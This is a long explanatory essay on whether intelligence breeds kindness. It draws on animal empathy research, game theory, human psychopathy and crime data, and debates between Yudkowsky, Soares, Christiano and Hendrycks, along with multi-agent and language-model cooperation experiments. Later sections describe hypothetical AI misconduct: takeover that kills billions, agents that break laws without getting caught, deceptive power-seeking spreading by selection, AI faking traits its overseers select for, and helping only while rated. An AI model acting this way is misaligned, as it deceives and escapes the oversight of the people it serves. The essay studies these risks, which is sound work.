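5. The brain represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways. Keeping a separate set of concepts for oneself would take about twice the storage and twice the experience to learn.
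6. Some of the badness of the animal's own pain therefore spills over onto hers, and the animal wants her pain to stop.

If this is right, an animal can come to care about others without kin selection or reciprocity. Millidge infers that empathy should vary in degree, be stronger towards those who resemble oneself, and be present to some extent in essentially all mammals. People do tend to feel more for species more closely related to them. Experiments also found that rats were quicker to let a companion out of water if they had been in water themselves, as we would expect if they were generalising from their own experience. But rats could also have evolved to respond this way, so the result doesn't favour Millidge's explanation very strongly.

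Millidge suggests that more powerful learners may have wider empathy, because they represent the world in more general terms, but he adds that they may also draw finer distinctions, which could narrow it. He also imagines AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, looking up the exact value of any situation instead of estimating it from experience. It would understand people's minds extremely well but, as he puts it, feel nothing if its actions caused them distress. So even in Millidge's account, empathy comes from a particular way of learning, and a more intelligent mind could lack it.

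Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, thinks the argument is plainly flawed. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu might feel well disposed towards feta when she first sees it. That first impression stops mattering once she has tasted feta, and adults form separate opinions of the two foods. Byrnes eating tofu and his friend Ahmed eating tofu are also similar events, but only the first leaves Byrnes tasting tofu and feeling full. A brain that can tell tofu from feta should have no trouble telling these events apart.

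Made-up numbers can illustrate his point. Suppose a baby values hugs at 10, and her estimate is the sum of two parts, one for "a hug is happening" and one for "it is happening to me". If she has only ever seen hugs that she was in, she can't tell which part matters, and her brain may assign 5 to each. When she first sees her brother being hugged, she expects a reward of 5 and gets nothing. If each disappointment reduces the first part by a fifth, it falls to 4, then 3.2, and is about 0.5 after she has seen him hugged ten times. Getting hugs herself in between would slow this down, but her estimates would still end up at 10 for her own hugs and 0 for his.

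Adults wince when they see somebody punched in the stomach, so some spillover seems to last. Byrnes replies that wincing takes little effort. If tensing the stomach protects us from one real blow, it is worth doing fifty times when no blow comes, and the brain has little reason to correct the mistake. But people have also endured torture and upended their lives out of concern for others. Learning should correct such harmful mistakes first, so Byrnes concludes that some specific evolved mechanism must maintain concern for others.

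Millidge partly agrees. In the discussion below his essay, he notes that people do become less sensitive to others' pain after seeing a lot of it. Where empathy lasts, he suggests, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supply its own reward or penalty. That would explain pleasure in an enemy's misfortune as well as pity for a friend. Evolution would still be part of the explanation, because something has to determine which rewards the brain supplies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much learning provides for evolution to build on.

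A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the right environment could preserve the spillover without any special mechanism. In a very social species whose young can't look after themselves, another animal's well-being often predicts one's own. In the hug example, suppose the baby's brother shares his food whenever he is happy, and this is worth 3 to her. Her estimate for his hugs would then settle at 3 instead of 0, and further learning would keep it there.

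Byrnes answers that people change their behavior when circumstances change. As a child he never drove a car, because it was illegal and dangerous, but once he was old enough he started without hesitation. Similarly, a child benefits from having healthy, happy parents, and if that were the only reason to care about them, the caring should end when the child becomes financially independent. The commenter replies that kindness, unlike most behavior, is useful almost everywhere, so people rarely have reason to drop it. That may be true of people, who nearly always need one another, but it gives little reason to expect lasting kindness from an agent whose situation really does change.

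In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett says he thinks useful habits can become moral principles. Where theft and violence usually backfire, people come to believe that these acts are wrong and not just imprudent, which keeps them from turning on one another as soon as they would benefit from it. Byrnes objects that most good habits never become moral. Wearing shoes that fit and using a bookmark are usually wise, but nobody feels guilty about losing their place in a book. He thinks people have an innate drive to take pride in the norms of those they admire. Barnett suspects that a sincere principle makes a person easier to trust, and that this may be why we moralise theft but not bookmarks. Both explanations involve human social life, and neither attributes the principle to intelligence.

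If Byrnes is right about how brains learn, intelligence would tend to weaken concern that comes from spillover. A faster learner would need fewer disappointments to distinguish seeing someone else hugged from being hugged itself. It would also notice sooner when someone else's happiness was no longer useful to it.

### Foresight in repeated dealings

An intelligent agent might cooperate simply because it can see where cheating leads. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. Each starts with 2 units of grain. Helping costs a farmer 1 unit and is worth 5 to the neighbour. A farmer's grain at the end of the year is then:

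| | Neighbour helps | Neighbour stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer helps | 6 | 1 |
| Farmer stays at home | 7 | 2 |

If there is only one harvest, a selfish farmer will stay at home, since doing so yields 7 rather than 6 if the neighbour helps, and 2 rather than 1 if the neighbour doesn't. The neighbour reasons the same way, so they end up with 2 each.

Now suppose the harvests go on indefinitely, and the neighbour will help every year until the farmer lets him down, and never again afterwards. Let d be how much the farmer values next year's grain compared with this year's. It is higher if he is patient and if he expects the two of them to remain neighbours. If he always helps, his harvests are worth

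6 + 6d + 6d² + … = 6/(1 − d)

If he stays at home this year, he gets 7 now and 2 in every later year, which is worth

7 + 2d + 2d² + … = 7 + 2d/(1 − d)

Helping is at least as good as cheating when d is 1/5 or more. With d at 1/2, helping is worth 12 and cheating 9. With d at 1/10, helping is worth about 6.7 and cheating about 7.2. The threshold is the cost of helping divided by the benefit, as in the rule for the evolution of reciprocity, but here the farmer helps because he thinks ahead, not because he inherited a habit that worked for his ancestors. Foresight can therefore lead a completely selfish agent to cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that he will. If the neighbour never helps, even a very patient farmer does best to stay at home.

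The farmer helps because his neighbour can punish him. Suppose he becomes the neighbour's landlord and can make him work every harvest, whether or not the farmer helps in return. The farmer now gets 7 units of grain a year by staying at home and 6 by helping, so he does better staying at home however patient he is. Patience even makes exploitation more attractive, because the extra unit each year is worth a total of 1/(1 − d) units of this year's grain, which is 2 if d is 1/2 and 10 if d is 9/10.

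Helping was therefore an instrumental goal, which the farmer dropped when his neighbour lost his power. *Sympathetic Minds* makes a similar point about aliens without sympathy. They might keep a treaty with us out of "calculated fear of reprisal", but they would never be our friends. Among animals of roughly equal strength that meet every day, this kind of cooperation could last a lifetime and look much like friendship. An observer would learn more by watching what happens when one partner is too old or injured to return a favour.

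McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated populations playing such games over many generations. Their prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the farmers'. Each of 50 individuals played all the others, using a small artificial neural network with up to ten units for computing and ten for memory. The network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. McNally and colleagues subtracted a penalty for network size from each individual's average payoff, because brains use a lot of energy. Individuals with higher resulting scores tended to leave more offspring, whose networks were then changed by random mutations.

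They ran this simulation ten times, for 50,000 generations each. They also ran it ten times with the snowdrift game, named for two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

In both games, selection for larger networks was strongest as cooperation rose above the level we would expect if the players met only once. Returning favours requires memory, which takes extra units. Larger networks also evolved to outwit one another. Some cooperated at first and then defected, while others learned to stop cooperating with partners that always defected.

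These results support the idea that cooperation makes animals intelligent. The argument from animals depends on the reverse, that intelligence makes animals cooperate, and the simulation gave less support for that. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less on average, with a correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game they cooperated slightly more, but the correlation of 0.009, though statistically significant, was too small to matter.

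In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Clever individuals that returned favours made cooperation common. Simple individuals that always cooperated could then spread, because they had no large network to maintain, but defectors could easily exploit them. Larger networks therefore made cooperation more variable and raised its peaks.

McNally and colleagues think this may help explain why, as other biologists have observed, the most cooperative species seem to be either very simple, like microbes and ants, or very clever, like humans and some whales and birds. Kinship accounts for cooperation in the simple species, and reciprocity may matter more in the clever ones. This gives some support to a link between intelligence and cooperation in nature. But the simulated networks responded only to payoffs, so nothing in them could count as concern for others.

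In another model, deliberation mainly helped agents to cheat. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, studied agents that could act on instinct or deliberate. Selection favoured either agents that defected by instinct and never deliberated, or agents that cooperated by instinct but used deliberation to switch to defection when defecting benefited them more. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, also connect cooperation with the evolution of deceit, using both theory and comparisons of primate species.

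### Reasoning towards a wider circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning can widen people's concern for others. He accepts that human altruism began with relatives and with partners who returned favours, but he adds that people in groups also have to justify themselves to one another. Someone who wants more than his share of the meat has to offer a reason that would apply to anyone in his position, and in doing so he admits that his own interests count for no more than theirs. People who reason this way may then notice that favouring their own group is just as arbitrary as favouring themselves, and later that favouring their own species is too. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step on may end up further along than they intended.

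Reasoning has clearly led some people to care more about distant strangers. In his best-known example, Singer asks us to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that we should wade in, even if it ruins our clothes. Singer then asks why it should matter whether the child is in front of us or in another country, where donating about what the clothes cost could save a life. Many readers have found no good answer, and some have given away a substantial part of their income.

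But Singer's argument starts with a reader who would save the child in the pond. Consistency requires us to treat the two children alike if there is no relevant difference between them, and someone who cared about neither could satisfy that requirement by walking past both. Singer could reply that we each know from our own case that pain is bad, and that it can't be bad only when it is ours. An agent without concern for others could still reject the first step, because it can want its own pain to stop without believing that pain in general is bad. The man arguing over the meat also has a motive to be impartial, because he needs the others to agree, but he wouldn't need to give them a reason if he could simply take the meat.

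The wider concern that reasoning has produced is also weak in most people. Barnett observes in the discussion of Byrnes's essay that people sincerely oppose genocides in distant countries, but few would give up much to prevent one. He expects that if killing animals for food became illegal and taboo, most people would come to see it as wrong. In that case, changes in law and custom would cause much of the moral change that Singer attributes to argument, although somebody would presumably have had to argue for those changes first.

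If Singer is right, the best evidence that intelligence widens concern comes from humans, because ravens and elephants presumably console one another without moral argument.

### Intelligence and antisocial behaviour in people

Comparing people with one another avoids some of the problems of comparing species. Very clever and less clever people have much the same kind of brain, and both grew up depending on others. If intelligence itself makes minds kinder, we might expect cleverer people to tend to be at least slightly kinder.

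*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies with a total of 46,784 participants. Psychopathy is a group of traits including callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsivity. Antisocial personality disorder, diagnosed in adults, and conduct disorder, diagnosed mostly in children and teenagers, are based more on behaviour. The correlations with overall intelligence were as follows.

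| Measure | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy as a whole | −0.07 |
| Interpersonal traits, such as superficial charm and manipulativeness | +0.14 |
| Affective traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | −0.13 |
| Conduct disorder | −0.11 |

The figure for affective traits is the most relevant, because those traits come closest to a lack of concern for others. It slightly favours critics of the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence and callousness both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.16 means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will be the less callous about 55% of the time. For psychopathy as a whole the figure is about 52%, where chance would give 50%. For comparison, *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) found an average correlation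 of 0.26 across 2,442 results.

More intelligent people also scored slightly higher on the interpersonal traits. We would expect roughly this if intelligence helped people charm and manipulate others, for whatever purpose. However, the results varied a good deal between studies, so the exact figures may not mean much.

The link with violent crime is stronger. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) followed 700,514 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test when they were conscripted at about 18. Among the men with full brothers in the study, those convicted of a violent crime averaged 3.9 on the test's nine-point scale, and the others averaged 5.2.

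Low intelligence may not itself cause violence, because a troubled home could both lower a boy's test score and make him violent. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. The coefficient linking intelligence to violent convictions was −0.19 in the whole sample of full brothers, but only −0.10 between brothers in the same family. For a man with the group's average chance of a conviction, 6.6%, scoring one point higher would mean a chance of about 4.5% under the first coefficient and about 5.4% under the second.

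Some of the difference between the coefficients comes from errors in the test, which matter more when we compare brothers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that these errors alone would probably have reduced the coefficient only to between −0.14 and −0.17. The rest of the difference probably comes from something brothers share, perhaps how their parents raised them. Most of the association remained, though, and the researchers conclude that childhood environment doesn't account for most of it.

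The remaining association may still not be an effect of intelligence. Brothers differ genetically, and genes that affect impulsivity could influence both test scores and violence. Frisell and colleagues also think that less intelligent offenders may be easier for the police to identify and may do worse under questioning and in court. Some researchers do treat ability as protective against crime. In Örebro University's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods* (2025), the criminologist Sofi Oskarsson says that strengthening children's cognitive and psychological abilities early on can reduce the risk of crime.

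Even if intelligence makes people less violent, it needn't do so by making them care more about others. An intelligent man may have a better job to lose, or be quicker to see that hitting a colleague will end badly. Barnett argues that in prosperous, peaceful societies, even psychopaths usually serve their own interests better by helping others than by hurting them. Self-interest, as in the farmers' example, would then explain much of the trend. To find out whether concern for others also plays a part, researchers would have to study harm that goes unpunished, which court records don't cover.

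### Clever people without much concern

The data don't support the idea that psychopaths are especially clever, although the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the features of psychopathy in 1941 and novelists have since made the brilliant psychopath a familiar figure. But the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy is only −0.07, so intelligence does almost nothing to rule psychopathy out. A person can therefore be good at planning, and understand other people well enough to deceive them, while having little concern for them. This counts against the view that intelligence is enough to produce concern, since these people have human brains and most of them grew up in human families.

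Millidge points out that psychopaths also tend to have poor emotional control, take pathological risks and have trouble learning from punishment. Their lack of empathy may be one symptom of a general fault in how they learn about rewards, and a mind without that fault might still acquire empathy. This would reconcile psychopathy with his account of how empathy arises, but it wouldn't show that intelligence produces empathy, because people with the fault can still score well on intelligence tests.

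Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues note that statistical studies find a continuous range of psychopathic traits, with no separate class of psychopaths. This supports Cooper's doubt that psychopaths entirely lack social instincts, but concern for others can still vary greatly among people of similar intelligence.

### Extending the human trend to machines

People who discuss AI risk disagree about how much the human correlation between intelligence and crime matters. In one online exchange, a critic of the orthogonality thesis complained that its defenders had paid too little attention to research on it. An opponent answered that large rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than small ones, but no one should trust a rocket a hundred times larger just because it continues the trend. The critic replied that large rockets are safer because engineers test them more thoroughly, whereas nobody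 tests clever brains more thoroughly than others. He thought that if intelligence and goals are independent in machines, somebody should explain why they don't seem to be in humans.

Prudence and the difficulty of catching clever offenders may explain much of the correlation between higher intelligence and less recorded crime. If concern for others does play a part, intelligence may only be building on sympathies that people already have, as Darwin thought. The correlation is evidence, at most, of how additional intelligence affects a mind that already has human feelings.

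The rocket comparison shows that we have to know why a trend exists before we extend it. If large rockets are safe because engineers test them, size does not make an untested rocket any safer. Similarly, if clever people are less violent mainly because they expect violence to be punished, their example gives us little reason to trust a machine that nobody could punish.

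## Checking whether the causes of animal concern exist in AI training

Family life and dependence on companions seem to explain most of the concern animals show for one another. To judge whether machines will be kind too, we need to know whether AI training contains these causes, or anything else that could have the same effect.

### Evolution and gradient descent, cause by cause

Natural selection favours motives that get more copies of an animal's genes passed on, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters directly. Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model might earn a high score for solving a maths problem or pleasing a user.

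In the table, "imitable" means that developers could add the cause on purpose.

| Cause of concern in animals | In AI training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | Absent | Networks have no offspring or siblings. Copies of one model are a little like twins, but people are not their relatives. |
| Dependent young | Absent, but imitable | Ordinary training tasks have no helpless creature in them. A simulated world could. |
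| Lasting partners | Mostly absent, but imitable | A model that predicts text or solves separate problems has no partner. Some researchers train agents in long series of games with each other. |
| Similar brains | Absent between machines and people, present between copies of a network | A network's structure is very unlike a human brain. |
| Limited ability to track kinship and favours | Imitable | Developers can restrict an agent's memory or hide who its partner is. |

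The last cause is animals' limited ability to tell which others they benefit from helping. A reed warbler can't tell a cuckoo chick from its own, so it feeds whatever is in its nest. Similarly, an animal that can't work out exactly who its relatives are, or who owes it a favour, may do best with a general fondness for those around it. It would have less use for that fondness if it could identify them perfectly.

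Recreating one cause of animal concern in AI training may not produce concern. In van Schaik's history of morality, friendships between unrelated adults drew on hormones and motives that parental care had already produced. An artificial agent that had a partner but lacked those motives might learn only to trade favours. But AI training has some possible causes of kindness that wild animals lack, including people who reward kind behaviour. Training on human text may also copy the results of human evolution without repeating the process.

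### The contingency argument

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a 2025 page on their book's website, that human kindness depended on a series of accidents. One was that our ancestors predicted other people by imagining themselves in the same position, a shortcut Yudkowsky had described in *Sympathetic Minds*. Our ancestors also needed allies, and they weren't yet clever enough to manage alliances by explicit reasoning. They therefore evolved feelings such as friendship and family love, which blurred into general goodwill. A companion page, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, adds that our ancestors lived in groups where it was hard to deceive others or keep track of who was related to whom.

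Culture then extended the goodwill to strangers, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this was also partly luck. They say slavery, for example, ended partly because many Christians believed God had made all people equal. They would like to think people would have rejected it anyway, but they doubt that history supports this.

If any of these accidents had gone differently, the result might have been less kind. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might know by instinct that one neighbour shares 50% of their ancestry and another 12.5%, help each accordingly, and feel no warmth towards anyone else. Aliens as closely related as ants in a nest might cooperate very well and feel nothing for outsiders.

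They write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only, say, 1% of alien species cared about beings like us. They think such care is much less likely still to appear spontaneously in an AI, because an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict text would reach its goals by a different route. It has no toes and no sense of pain, so it can't begin to understand a stubbed toe by imagining its own. They liken someone who expects kindness from an AI to someone who has only seen human arms and expects a robot's arm to contain blood. A robot arm works perfectly well on electricity, without the blood that human arms need.

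The part of this story about our ancestors seems too focused on primates. Rats free trapped cagemates and voles comfort their mates, and neither has much tribal politics. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the roots of concern may go back far before primates. If it began with parental care, aliens with helpless young might develop it fairly often. But the 1% refers to concern for outsiders, which is much rarer in animals than concern for companions. The rats freed rats of another strain only if they had lived with one of that strain.

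The comparison with robot arms shows that a machine could be clever without being kind, but it doesn't show what gradient descent will produce. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that gradient descent tends to use whatever mechanism is easiest, even if this builds in drives that nobody intended. Human goodwill was, by their own account, a by-product of this sort. They could reply that few of the many possible by-products are kind. Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed in 2023 mainly about how few.

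### Christiano's replies to Soares

Soares had written that the wish for all kinds of minds to flourish is a human value, and that AI would not acquire it by default. Christiano accepted this, and thought that if AI took over the world, there was about a 50% chance that it would kill billions of people. But he disputed the further suggestion that such an AI would care so little about people that it would simply use them as raw material.

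Christiano defined kindness as caring at least slightly that weak agents get what they want. He thought humanity would devote more than a millionth of its resources to this, and he understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Even a very small fraction could matter a great deal. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave us that light while giving up very little.

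Christiano's first argument was that the one highly intelligent kind of mind we have observed, our own, has this kindness, so it is odd to be confident that AI will have a million times less. A sceptic could answer that every species may think its own quirks are natural, and that we single out kindness only because we have it. Christiano replied that this would be a fair objection to predicting that AI will love art, since we would ask about art only because we happen to like it. But he argued that any species that builds a powerful AI will want to know whether the AI will be kind, even if the species isn't kind itself.

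Christiano's second argument was that the more causes human kindness has, the less likely it is that humans are unusually kind by chance. Yudkowsky had listed about ten causes, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict others. Christiano saw no reason to think that humans were unusually lucky in all of them. The causes also seemed to add together, each contributing a little, so good and bad luck would tend to average out.

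How common kindness is depends partly on whether its causes add together or are all required. Suppose ten features of a species each have an independent, even chance of favouring kindness. If any one of them is enough to produce a little, all but about one species in a thousand (1 in 1,024) will have some, but if all ten are required, only about one in a thousand will. The evidence from animals somewhat favours the first possibility, because different species seem to become helpful in different ways. Marmosets share childcare, prairie voles form lifelong pairs, and African grey parrots help partners without breeding cooperatively.

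Christiano's argument requires the possible causes of concern for others to be independent of one another. But an AI lacks relatives, young and a humanlike brain all because it did not evolve as an animal. Several of the causes are therefore not independent for an AI, and the argument works better for aliens than for AIs unless training supplies causes of its own.

Christiano's third argument is that AI training also favors kindness. He says that being kind to people is an excellent strategy during training, that developers strongly expect AI systems to seem kind, and that the systems learn to imitate people, who are often kind. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce substitutes for kindness, much as evolution gave us a taste for energy-rich food and we ended up wanting ice cream. Christiano answers that humans have stayed fairly kind in conditions very unlike those they evolved in, even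 though the pressures that made them kind look weaker than the pressures on AI.

People who rate an AI's behaviour can reward only the kindness they see. A system that helps because helping is rewarded would get the same score as one whose goal is people's wellbeing, but the first might behave very differently once nobody was rating it.

Finally, Christiano stressed that he was talking about tiny amounts of kindness. A motive that uses a millionth of an agent's resources is hardly a handicap, so selection would do little to remove it. An agent with more varied and disorderly preferences is also more likely to have a kind one. He responded to the idea that kindness comes from evolution's shortcuts by arguing that neural networks have shortcuts too, and nobody has shown that theirs are less likely to lead to kindness. Humans can also easily tell relatives from strangers and the strong from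 the weak, yet they still care a little about weak strangers, so their kindness doesn't come only from an inability to track whom it benefits them to help.

The same argument allows for tiny amounts of other motives. One participant in a related discussion asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also take slight pleasure in exercising power over others. Christiano agreed that the AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and claimed only that it probably wouldn't be completely indifferent to them. Another participant pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, so a small amount of kindness can easily be outweighed by a larger motive.

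Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped our motives while our ancestors were not very clever. If it had kept shaping them for long enough after our ancestors became clever, they might have learned to calculate when kindness was worthwhile and eventually lost the feeling. AI developers do keep training their systems after the systems become clever. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, but he granted that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. Winning ruthless price wars might be such a task, but explaining algebra probably wouldn't be.

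Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply grant its wishes. There are many ways to "satisfy" a weak agent's preferences, and most of them might go badly for us. For example, an AI could grant people wishes that ruined them. Christiano replied that a kind helper who sees that its help is unwelcome will try something else. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than he had before that a misaligned AI would keep people around and change them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

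### Whether other animals enlarge the sample

Christiano argued from one species. Ravens, elephants and parrots give him more evidence if he only wants to show that minds can come to care about their companions in several ways. The rough count of independent origins ranged from two to seven.

But Christiano's argument requires minds that care about weak outsiders, and there are few examples of this in animals. Binti Jua protected a human child, but she is one gorilla, and the child was small and helpless. Most of the experiments involve mates, cagemates or members of the same group. Chimpanzees, which are among the most intelligent animals, sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups.

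All of these animals also evolved, and mammals, parrots and crows feed their young. They are therefore a better guide to aliens that raise their young than to anything made by gradient descent. Studying more animals like them won't teach us much about AI.

### Hendrycks and natural selection among machines

AI researchers also disagree about whether AI is subject to natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it is, and that selection will tend to make AI selfish. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three because AI systems differ from one another, companies and armies prefer some of them, and developers copy the successful ones.

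Suppose two firms use AI agents to run their business. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other firms may then copy it. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people and seek power to spread in this way, even if nobody set out to build them. Because developers can produce new versions quickly, this change could happen much faster than evolution in animals.

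Hendrycks then considers whether the causes of cooperation in nature could prevent this, and he thinks most of them would fail or backfire:

- Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for us.
- Kin selection would make AI systems favour one another. We are much more closely related to cows than to any machine, and that hasn't helped the cows. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but with a relatedness of about zero the conclusion is the same.)
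- Competition between groups produces loyalty inside the group and hostility outside it, as in chimpanzees, and humans might be outside.
- Moral reasoning might lead to conclusions that are bad for us. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible might replace people with digital minds that used less space and energy.

He is more hopeful about measures that people would have to take deliberately, such as better incentives, an artificial conscience and regulation.

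In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer that selection produces selfishness mainly when it is blind. Dog breeding meets all three of Hendrycks's conditions, yet most breeds are friendly, because breeders don't let aggressive dogs have puppies. Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated too, since people decide which systems to develop and release, and they mostly want obedient ones. The result depends on what the people doing the selecting want, so domestication doesn't make AI safe. People also breed fighting dogs, and they could build AI weapons.

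Hendrycks worries that competition leaves AI developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The comparison is weaker when someone other than the customer suffers the harm. Passengers want a safe aeroplane, but a firm might be happy with an AI agent that cheats other firms.

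Another objection is that a clever AI could work out which traits people are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish to do this, so the objection assumes part of what it is meant to prove. They accept that deceptive AI could be catastrophic for other reasons, but don't count that as natural selection. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves and competing for resources without human control, selection would be blind again and could produce machines that fight for dominance.

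Dogs may make domestication look easier than it is. Breeders did not have to create affection from nothing, because wolves already lived in families and cared for their young. Even so, thousands of years of breeding haven't stopped dogs from biting, as Boudry (2025) notes. Developers have much finer control over a network than breeders have over a dog, but the network starts with no family instincts to build on.

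### If AI has no instinct for kindness, it may have none for dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we shouldn't expect AI to be kind, because it did not evolve as we did. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Boudry quotes, concludes from the same fact that AI has no survival instinct. In his view, "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". This claim is close to the orthogonality thesis, though he uses it to reassure people.

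A male chimpanzee's patience with infants and his ambition to lead the group both come from natural selection. If an AI's lack of that history removes a reason to expect patience from it, it also removes a reason to expect ambition. But the lack of that history isn't a reason to expect the AI to be impatient or unambitious.

The symmetry applies only to motives an agent has for their own sake. A machine might also seek power as a means to other goals, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests, and Boudry and Friederich deliberately set this possibility aside. Kindness can be a means too, but the farmer in the harvest example stopped helping once he could force his neighbour to work, whereas power would have stayed useful to him. The lack of an evolutionary history therefore gives some reassurance about machines that would enjoy dominating people, but much less about machines whose goals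 people obstruct.

### Agents that learn together

Researchers can test some of these ideas by training simple agents in a shared environment. In an influential early example, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built two small computer games and trained pairs of agents to play them, rewarding each agent only for its own score.

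In the first game, Gathering, the agents collected apples. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a while. Firing earned no reward, but an agent could collect more apples while its rival was away. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey. A wolf could catch it alone, but both earned more if they were close together when one caught it.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks fired at rivals more often in Gathering than agents with smaller ones, but also hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A larger network made the harder behaviour easier to learn, whether it was helpful or harmful. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the result shows that greater ability can reduce cooperation in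 one setting and increase it in another.

More surprisingly, agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival takes effort now and brings extra apples later. By contrast, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which self-interested learners come to cooperate if they value the future enough. The two results are compatible, because valuing the future favours whichever behaviour brings more reward later.

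A recent experiment shows how cooperation can emerge among selfish learners that play together for a long time. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds in each match. Half of an agent's matches were against another learner, and half were against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate, and Weis and colleagues traced this to three steps:

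1. Because opponents varied so much, each agent learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the match and adapt to it.
2. This made the agent easy to extort. An opponent could play in such a way that the agent's best response was to cooperate more, while the opponent took the larger share.
3. When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

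When the researchers removed the simple programs, or told the agents who they were playing, the agents went back to defecting. The latter result loosely resembles the idea that people became kind partly because they couldn't keep track of everyone around them. But the agents that cooperated did so under pressure from one another, and nothing in the experiment suggests concern. In the second step, Weis and colleagues paired a new learner with an agent that had frozen parameters but could still adapt during a match. The new learner exploited it. Cooperation appeared when each side could put pressure on the other, which people might not be able to do with a far more capable machine.

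Reputation can support cooperation in larger groups, but it works less well as they grow. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents started with no rules about reputation and had to learn how to use it. They cooperated about 73% of the time in groups of 10, 40% in groups of 30, and 34% in groups of 60. The paper suggests that gossip takes longer to travel through a larger group.

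### Language models that play against one another

Language models make it possible to study much more capable agents, although these models do most of their learning before the game starts. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In one test, each of four players chose whether to keep 100 points or put them into a pot, which was doubled and shared equally among all four. A player who contributed would get back only 50 points from their own contribution, but if everyone contributed, each would end up with 200.

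The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

When Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds of a game, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o and earned more than it did. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a game where players could also enforce norms.

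These results are evidence against the idea that better reasoning automatically makes an agent more cooperative. Claude hardly changed, so they don't show that reasoning makes every agent selfish. The models are also old now, and the differences between companies suggest that training matters at least as much as reasoning.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four games of this general kind and found that newer models did not cooperate more. In games played only once, all the modern models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the models that defected were following instructions, which is poor evidence about what they want.

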